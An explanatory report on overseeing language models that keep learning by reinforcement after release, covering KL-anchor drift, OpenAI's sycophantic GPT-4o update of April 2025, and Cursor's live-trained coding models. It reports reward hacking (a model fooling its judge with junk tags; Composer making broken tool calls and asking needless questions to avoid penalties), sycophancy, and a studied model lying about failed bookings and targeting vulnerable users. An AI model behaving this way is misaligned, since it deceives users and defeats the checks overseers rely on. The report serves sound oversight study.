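# Governing AI models that keep learning by reinforcement after release

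## How reinforcement learning changes a model already in use

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that the developer or others can adapt to many tasks. Chatbots and coding assistants run on large language models, which are foundation models for text. A foundation model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. The model stays the same unless someone changes its weights.

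Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers mostly do this before release, but some continue afterwards, in occasional batches or in a continuous loop, while the public is using the model. This ongoing reinforcement learning creates a problem for oversight because it gradually replaces the model that testers examined with one they haven't tested.

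### One turn of the loop

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The pretrained model continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model prompts paired with good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, which are then scored.

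Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a fairly typical version, which runs as follows.

1. The system draws a prompt from a training set, say a mathematics problem.
2. The current model writes several answers to it (16 in their experiments).
3. Each answer receives a reward, a single number. In mathematics this can simply record whether the final result is right.
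4. The system subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference, the "advantage", is positive for answers that beat the average.
5. An optimiser nudges the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so.

A standard batch held 48 prompts with 16 answers each, for a total of 768 answers, and the longest run went through 7,400 updates. If all 16 answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing because every advantage is zero.

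A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point in this process, and a company releases one of these checkpoints. The answers in step 2 are on-policy data, meaning the current model wrote them ("policy" is the field's word for a model considered as a chooser of outputs). In practice, the answers often come from a slightly older version. Khatri and colleagues let the machines that write answers fall up to eight updates behind the machines that train. Still, the model largely generates its own training data, so the habits of one version shape what the next one learns from. Once a model is deployed, its habits also shape users' reactions, because users can only react to what the current version wrote.

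### Rewards are stand-ins

The reward signal can come from a rule that checks the answer, from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, or from a language model acting as a judge. It can also come from user approval, which played a part in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. All of these are proxies for what the developer wants, and a model can learn to raise the proxy without doing what it was meant to measure, a problem known as reward hacking.

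Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen family on school mathematics, with another small Qwen model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answers, but its scores rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early and then collapsed, because the model being trained had started to fill its answers with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags that caused the judge to misgrade them. The larger of the two models trained this way started at 37.5% accuracy and ended at 1.9%.

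Reinforcement learning can damage a model's reasoning even when its answer is correct. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model, M-Thinker, that answered a Thai mathematics question correctly while reasoning in a jumble of English and Chinese. An automatic language detector rated the text as more than 99.9999% Thai. Anyone monitoring only the reward and the final answer would have missed the problem.

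Rule-based rewards are harder to fool, but they can still skew training toward easy problems. In another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a model rewarded only by rules kept improving slightly on the easiest mathematics problems after step 250, while its accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. They count this as a form of hacking. That may be too strong a word for such small differences, but an overall score would hide them.

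### A penalty for drifting, and an anchor that moves

The usual defence is to charge the model for moving away from a trusted earlier version of itself. Training then maximises

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the current model, x a prompt, y an answer and R(x, y) the reward for that answer. E means the average over prompts and the current model's answers. π₀ is the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the current model favours answers that the reference would rarely give. β (beta) is the penalty per unit of divergence. A high β keeps the model close to the reference, and a β of zero removes the penalty.

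The reference is typically a frozen snapshot from after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines it. As long as it stays frozen, the penalty applies to the total distance travelled. But suppose that a developer trains a model, releases it, and starts the next cycle with the released checkpoint as the new reference. For a given reward, the model that maximises the formula above is

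π₁(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward (the symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one). If π₁ becomes the reference and training runs again, it multiplies the probabilities by the same factor again. After i cycles the exponent is i·R(x, y)/β, the same as in a single run against the original model with a penalty of β/i, as Ackermann and colleagues state. After ten cycles, the effective penalty for moving away from the version first assessed is therefore a tenth as strong, even though β itself is unchanged.

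In a hypothetical case, a model at first gives one flattering answer for every hundred plain ones, and the reward for flattery is higher by exactly β. Each cycle multiplies the odds of flattery by about 2.7, so flattering answers outnumber plain ones by roughly three to two after five cycles and by 220 to one after ten. The divergence between one cycle's model and the next never gets much above 0.12, but the divergence from the original reaches about 2.1 by the fifth cycle. A reviewer who compares each release with the previous one would see a series of small changes.

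This result applies to ideal optima under an unchanging reward. Developers stop training early and change their rewards, so actual drift may be slower or may partly cancel out. Resets can also improve training. Ackermann and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of resetting by lowering β in a single run, and they attribute it to resets steering training towards regions where the reward is more accurate. On a summarisation task, a one-billion-parameter model trained with resets beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, against 62.2% with a fixed anchor. But on a second dataset, resets did no better than the ordinary penalty at two of three model sizes.

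Developers also reset the reference model because long runs break down. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a sharp drop in programming scores when a run continued with the same settings. Its developers restored stability by refreshing both the reference and the optimiser's internal state. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes "reference drift", in which the reward rises steadily and the run looks like a success while scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends keeping the base model as a fixed reference and either raising β or stopping sooner, because refreshing the reference weakens the tie to the base model's capabilities. All these resets happened within a single training programme, but the same arithmetic applies to resets between public releases.

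Many recent training recipes omit the penalty for drifting from an earlier model. The base algorithm of Khatri and colleagues has none, and Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent examples of leaving it out where rules supply the reward, because it slows learning. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't refer to an earlier model, so developers have to catch drift through testing.

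### How far the gains go, and how repeatable they are

Developers describe reinforcement learning as scalable when gains grow predictably with the computing power spent on it. The main evidence is the study by Khatri and colleagues, which used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that train these models). They fitted performance to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

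C is the compute spent, and R(C) is the share of test problems solved at that point. R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is how steeply the curve climbs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since revised to cover this work, points out that the formula separates raising the ceiling from reaching it faster, two aims that people often confuse. Some technical details affect the ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61.

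Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an eight-billion-parameter model, and performance over the remaining 50,000 closely followed the curve's forecast. The test problems were 1,000 items held back from the same mathematics collection that supplied the training prompts. Performance on a separate mathematics competition also rose, but the study mainly shows that progress is predictable on the kind of task that earns the reward.

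The effects of reinforcement learning can be harder to predict outside mathematics. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a model from Google's Gemma family on identical mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The researchers also fitted curves to the first 200 training steps of two Qwen runs and used them to forecast performance up to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The forecasts held for mathematics but were unreliable for coding and planning. A simpler curve, which assumes that every doubling of compute brings the same gain, fitted the mathematics run but increasingly overestimated performance when the training mix included code. Meta has reported this steady pattern of gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model.

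A model's score can also rise while its range of solution strategies narrows. Cheng and colleagues counted distinct solution strategies per question and found that the average fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Most commonly, the trained model was right more often on its first try but solved fewer problems when allowed 1,024 tries. But on a puzzle that the original model almost never solved, the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. For a model in public use, this suggests that a gain on the rewarded skill is weak evidence about how well the model does users' other tasks, and that an update aimed at one skill calls for new tests of many.

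Whether training is stable and repeatable is a separate question from how well it scales. Khatri and colleagues ran their recipe three times, and the fitted ceiling on its mathematics score varied by about 0.02 either way. That is reassuring, but they had chosen this recipe for its stability, and some of the alternatives they tried became unstable beyond roughly 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Two runs could also match on mathematics and still produce models that respond differently to an upset user or a request for dangerous advice.

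### Who keeps training after release

Most developers update their models in batches. They gather feedback and new tasks, train the model separately from the live product, test the result and release it as a new checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. One obstacle to updating weights during use is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training to overwrite what a model already knew.

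A second arrangement retrains the model in a continuous loop on data from live users. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has shipped new versions of its own coding model as often as every five hours. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a research version of this loop, in which the developer deploys the model, collects records of its work on the user's side, uses them to update the weights on its own servers, and redeploys the model. The paper presents this as a virtuous circle in which better models produce better data, but the same feedback could presumably also carry a bad habit from one version to the next.

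Companies other than the original developer can also do this training. A customer, or a "downstream modifier" (a company that further trains another company's foundation model), can tune a model on its own traffic. Datawizz (2026) sells a service for this. The company says its service turns a customer-support team's edits to suggested replies into preference data, counts reopened tickets as failures, and requires each update to pass tests on real traffic before rollout. The original developer may never see the resulting weights.

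Many other changes alter behaviour without changing the weights. A company can rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), give the model a memory of past chats, or route requests to a different model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from deployment feedback while their weights stay fixed. Any of these changes might look just like retraining to a user.

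Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, classify 48 techniques along six dimensions, including how long a change lasts. They divide weight changes into scheduled updates, ad hoc updates, accumulation over a fixed list of new tasks, and open-ended accumulation from streaming data. Instructions or examples supplied during a session last only for that session, whereas a production system prompt persists as a versioned part of the system even though it doesn't change the weights. The taxonomy places reinforcement learning on language models under scheduled or ad hoc updates, which fits training in batches. Continuous training looks more like open-ended accumulation, which Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi think exceeds anything a developer could specify in advance in a change plan.

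In December 2025 no laboratory offered a general-purpose model whose weights update from everyday use. That still appears to be true in October 2026, though the evidence is thin. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website that was online by June 2026, treats such updating as something laboratories do not yet do, and no laboratory seems to have announced it since. Cursor's model is not a counterexample, because it is specialised. Some insiders expected faster progress. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer, predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

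People disagree about whether laboratories will need to keep training models by reinforcement after release. The essay sets out the optimists' case that a model might instead hold months of experience in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, with no change to its weights. It also notes that reinforcement learning works best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in identical, replayable environments, which live websites don't provide. Learning from live users is arguably harder still, since a conversation usually yields one answer and one reaction rather than 16 answers to compare.

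Batches and specialised loops are enough to cause the governance problem, because most checks apply to a single version of a model. Testers evaluate a checkpoint, which must pass the company's release gate (the tests and decisions required before users receive it). Gabe Goodhart of IBM, in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, says that "modern AI relies on static weights to build trust" and that what worked yesterday should work today. Ongoing reinforcement learning instead produces a series of versions, each perhaps only slightly different from the last. Somebody then has to decide how large a difference calls for a new assessment, and whether to measure it from the previous release or from the last fully assessed version.

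## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval as a reward

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users or flatter them when it should have corrected them. Users reported that ChatGPT had praised absurd business ideas and, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication.

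The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of how it trained the update and why its release checks did not block the model.

### What changed in training

According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in ChatGPT in May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them in one model. The April version combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

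One of the changes in the update added a reward signal computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Adding a new reward signal can change which answer training favors, even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose training uses a weighted sum of two signals. The primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data score the flattering answer two points higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest answer scores higher by 0.7 points overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights.

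It isn't clear how new the use of approval data was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had collected thumbs data for years and was surprised that it had apparently not used them this way before. But OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such ratings as an ordinary part of how the company shapes its models. There is also second-hand evidence of earlier use. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, the blogger ziyunli's notes on a Wall Street Journal article, describes an internal method called "local user preference optimization", which trained GPT-4o on head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. If that is right, the April update gave more weight to a signal that had already made GPT-4o popular.

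### The release review, stage by stage

**Offline evaluations** ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discouraged it. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

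Failing OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a model's launch, but the tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health, and potentially frontier models faced further tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks. The update seems to have passed, since only the candidates with the highest intelligence and safety scores went on to user testing. A model that encourages a well-meaning user's bad plan can still do well on tests designed around malicious users.

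**Expert spot checks.** OpenAI staff talk to each new model before launch, in what they call "vibe checks". Some testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says this testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. Their sources say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, the testers' concerns rested on impressions, while the other evaluations produced numbers.

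In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the candidate model to a small group of users and compared their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the existing model. Users preferred the candidate and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told the Times. The test measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it gave the launch little independent support. Training had pushed the model towards answers that users approve of, so a high approval rate showed that training had worked, but was very weak evidence that approval was the right target.

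OpenAI weighed the good metrics against the testers' doubts and chose to launch the update. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and the A/B test over the people who had tried the model.

### Five days in April

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early use over the next two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem without changing the weights. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users, with paid users to follow, as Fortune reported.

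The restored version, a late-March update known as GG, was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go further back because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI called GG "more balanced", which is fair if the comparison is with HH. GG might have compared less well with a version from 2024, but that comparison would have required a tested older version that the company was willing to treat as the standard.

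### Why approval is a risky reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Let A equal 1 when an answer endorses a user's false claim and 0 when it doesn't. For a model that reaches the optimum of the penalised objective in the previous section, the rate of endorsement changes by

Cov(A, exp(R/β)) / E[exp(R/β)]

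where R is the reward, β the penalty for drifting, and both the covariance and the average run over the original model's answers. In words, sycophancy rises exactly when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the answers that the original model already gives and the reward scores highly. Under light training, it is enough to ask whether agreement earns more on average than correction. Under heavy training, a few rare flattering answers with extremely high rewards can raise the rate even if correction earns more on average.

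The size of the change also depends on how often the model endorsed the false claim before training. If endorsement earns exactly β more than correction, as in the earlier flattery example, one round of training raises a 10% endorsement rate to about 23%, while a model that never endorses the claim stays at zero. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments, and that the direction of the bias predicted which way behaviour drifted. They propose deducting just enough reward for agreement to stop sycophancy rising above its original level. This requires a person or another model to recognise when a user's claim is false.

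Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which showed how far training on user approval might change a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, and placed it in four kinds of conversation: therapy-like talk, booking a trip, advice on risky actions and political questions. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the cycle, using about 128,000 opening prompts in all.

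Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use when users wanted encouragement. It also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because simulated customers who couldn't see the error rewarded the lie. In a further test, only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and to encourage harm with them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

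The obvious defences worked poorly. Ordinary safety examples, even at 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though they improved scores on public safety benchmarks. When the researchers had another model filter out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but started talking customers out of travelling. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no change after the approval training, and they showed none for the model that targeted 2% of users.

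These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that the simulated feedback isn't realistic in every setting. GPT-4o's flattery was also broad enough for the public to notice within a weekend, so it doesn't confirm the finding about targeting. The finding is still worrying for release decisions based on A/B tests, because these tests average over users. A model that pleases 98% of people honestly and pleases the other 2% while harming them would score very well.

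Later research complicates the explanation that people like flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three collections of human preferences. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but the gap was only 10.6 percentage points in a set rated by paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in a set designed to sample diverse values across five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right.

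But in Chatbot Arena the gap rose to 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a poor justification for how they had treated someone. In the five-country set, the gap was slightly negative for the same kind of claim. Chatbot Arena seems the closest of the three datasets to a thumbs-up button, so approval data from a live product may have a similar problem. The difference between the datasets also suggests that a developer could reduce the problem by choosing raters differently and rebalancing the data.

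Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against judges told to reward values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges played those values down. The researchers had picked these values as likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Across 14 already trained models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points. That fits OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, and it means a test on a blank account may understate the sycophancy regular users see.

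More capable models may be less sycophantic. *Check My Work?* (2025), which simulates students asking for help, reports that models often switched to an answer the student had mentioned, but stronger models did so less. However, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) criticises existing evaluations for concentrating on single questions, when real users work through problems over many turns.

### What the law required that month

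No AI-specific law in force in April 2025 seems to have required OpenAI to announce the update, test the model again or report what had happened. The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began only in August 2025. The Act's ban on certain harmful manipulative practices already applied, but it doesn't require notice of an update. The United States had no federal statute on the matter, and California and New York had not yet enacted their laws on frontier developers. General consumer-protection and liability law did apply, and families have since sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT.

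OpenAI itself decided to release the update, rolled it back, and wrote the post-mortems. It admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to make behaviour problems grounds for blocking a launch, add sycophancy tests to its review and give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" test for users and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In the shorter account, OpenAI also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training and to let users choose between several personalities.

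OpenAI introduced the sycophancy tests with its next flagship model, GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users. OpenAI released the new personalities at the same time and said they met its internal bar for sycophancy. The statement, as quoted in Dataconomy's *GPT 5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025), gives no figure for the bar.

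Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) contained no sycophancy score, but it did include results from two newer tests that OpenAI had added to its pre-release review. One covers conversations with users who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and the other covers unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot. Each test's score is the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies in deliberately difficult conversations.

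| Version of the default chat model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August 2025 | 0.251 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October 2025 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 0.883 | 0.945 |

GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the version it replaced but much better than the version before that. OpenAI launched it and said it would investigate further. Results on live traffic were slightly better for mental health and slightly worse for emotional reliance, but too uncertain to show whether the model had got worse. The decision to launch was defensible, but it shows that a decline in behaviour from one version to the next doesn't automatically block a release, and the addendum doesn't state what score would block one.

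OpenAI has kept improving its testing since then. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the final reply, to estimate before release how it would behave in real use. It also used simulated users who adapt to the model's answers over a long conversation. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback, but it is unclear whether this was the opt-in test for ordinary users that OpenAI had said it was considering. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.992 on an adaptive test of emotional reliance in March 2026, compared with 0.945 for GPT-5.1 Instant.

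OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. Its *Model Release Notes* now cover small changes, such as a March 2026 update that reduced teaser phrases at the end of answers. They also disclose a June 2025 rollback of o4-mini, less than a week after deployment, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. But the notes rarely explain known limitations. Two entries from June 2025 explain them, but the entries for updates to the default chat model in February, March and May 2026 don't. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time by changing its settings, not its weights, and reduced one setting by accident. The change appeared in an entry dated 4 February.

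There is little public evidence on whether OpenAI kept its promise about long-term satisfaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025, and that a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. According to ziyunli's notes, engineers kept relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

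### A process failure, or something that will recur?

OpenAI attributes the episode to a failure of process, in which it lacked a test for sycophancy and misread the evidence it had. The GPT-5 results support this view, because the measured rate of sycophancy fell sharply once the company measured it and trained against it. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

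The opposing view is that any reward based on approval will keep producing failures of this kind, because some people will always approve of things that are bad for them. Shapira and colleagues' formula supports this view, as does the booking assistant that found a subtler trick once lying no longer earned reward. The remedy used for GPT-5 has a similar weakness. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward and then reported a fall in sycophancy. If the same kind of grader produced both the reward and the reported result, some of the fall may have come from the model learning how to score well with that grader.

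OpenAI described GPT-5's router, which picks the model that answers each question, as continuously trained on signals that include users' preference rates. User approval therefore still shapes the product after release, though the risk is smaller because the router doesn't write the answers.

OpenAI's view seems right about the flattery of April 2025, which was easy to recognise and would have been caught by a fairly simple test. It is less convincing about user approval as a reward in general. OpenAI added its sycophancy test after the public had found the problem, and training on the approval of hundreds of millions of users has many chances to reinforce a habit that pleases people and that nobody has yet thought to measure.

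## Cursor's coding models: a new version as often as every five hours

OpenAI had enough time between major updates to GPT-4o for staff trials and an A/B test. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, has retrained and released a model within hours.

Cursor has described how it repeatedly retrains two models on users' reactions. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole tasks by reading files, changing code and running commands. Almost all public information about this training comes from Cursor and its business partners, so the performance figures below are the company's own.

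### Tab and the value of silence

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, put its traffic at over 400 million requests a day and gave a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

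0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

According to Jain, GitHub's rival assistant, Copilot, held back bad suggestions in 2022 by putting a small statistical filter with 11 inputs in front of the model and hiding any suggestion that scored below 15%. Anyone with access to such a filter can read the threshold directly. Cursor instead trains the threshold into Tab's weights, so an outsider would have to infer it from how Tab behaves.

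Cursor's training method also explains the pace. It estimates which way to adjust the weights, θ, from the formula

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, π is the probability that the model would do it, R is the reward and J is the average reward. The estimate is correct only if the actions came from the model that Cursor is training. After each update, Cursor needs users' reactions to the new version before it can take the next step, so the training method itself requires frequent releases. In September 2025 one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

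The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people were working as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the gain came from showing users fewer suggestions that they would have rejected. That helps users concentrate, but it doesn't show that their code improved.

### The Composer loop

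Composer can do more damage than Tab because it acts on a whole codebase. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described its loop in March 2026:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions.
3. Cursor converts the responses into reward signals.
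4. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
5. The new version goes through evaluation suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
6. If the results show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint.

The cycle takes about five hours, so running it continuously would produce nearly five versions a day, or about 1,750 a year. Users receive these versions through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. Jackson and colleagues don't mention whether a person approves each release. Staff conversations like those that raised doubts about GPT-4o would be hard to fit into this schedule.

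The live loop comes at the end of a much longer training process. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, explained why in the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. People give no feedback on a model they don't want to use, so the model has to be good before the loop can improve it. Cursor does most of the training on simulated coding tasks, where the model can attempt each task many times. Feedback from live users is noisier and requires large batches.

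Composer also depends on another company's model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on a large dataset, mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench, and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started from the same Kimi checkpoint, according to Cursor and the newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

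Moonshot published Kimi's weights, so it doesn't have to be involved in checking what Cursor builds from them, and its own tests of Kimi provide little evidence about a model that has changed this much. Under EU guidelines, Cursor's responsibility for the result depends partly on whether it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Cassano hoped that later versions of Composer would start from a base model of Cursor's own.

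In A/B tests of the live loop on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting levels. It is also unclear how closely the first two measures resemble the reward signal, which Cassano declined to describe when asked about it on the podcast. If Cursor rewards the model for edits that persist and then tests whether its edits persist, the result has the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o.

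### Two ways around a bad score

Cursor has disclosed two reward hacks from this work. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or access the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it was never penalized for those failures.

This could have happened without anything like a plan. When the model made a valid call on a hard task and then failed, training made that behaviour less likely, but it didn't penalise broken calls. Over many updates, broken calls would become more common on hard tasks because they were the only behaviour that training never discouraged. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company found the problem.

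The other hack was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. An agent should ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made editing more attractive than asking another question. Without intervention, further training would have sharply reduced how often Composer edited code. Cursor caught the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward function.

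Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works as intended because making no suggestion is often the right response to a keystroke. But Composer's users have asked for something, so letting the agent do nothing without penalty encourages it to avoid the work.

### Do live users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, since a model can exploit any weak point between data collection and reward. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be noticed, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will notice that it isn't getting done.

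This argument has some merit, because programmers find out fairly quickly when code doesn't run. Cassano also reports that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then try tricks that earn reward in the simulation. Training on real sessions removes that opportunity.

However, the two disclosed hacks are weak evidence for the claim. Cursor's monitoring caught the excess of questions, and Cursor doesn't credit user complaints with exposing either problem. Monitoring works in simulations too. During reinforcement learning for Composer 2, Cursor noticed the model leaving long reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal and ignoring its other tools. *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists these among the behaviours that led the company to add new rewards. Monitoring the right metric seems to have mattered more than having real users.

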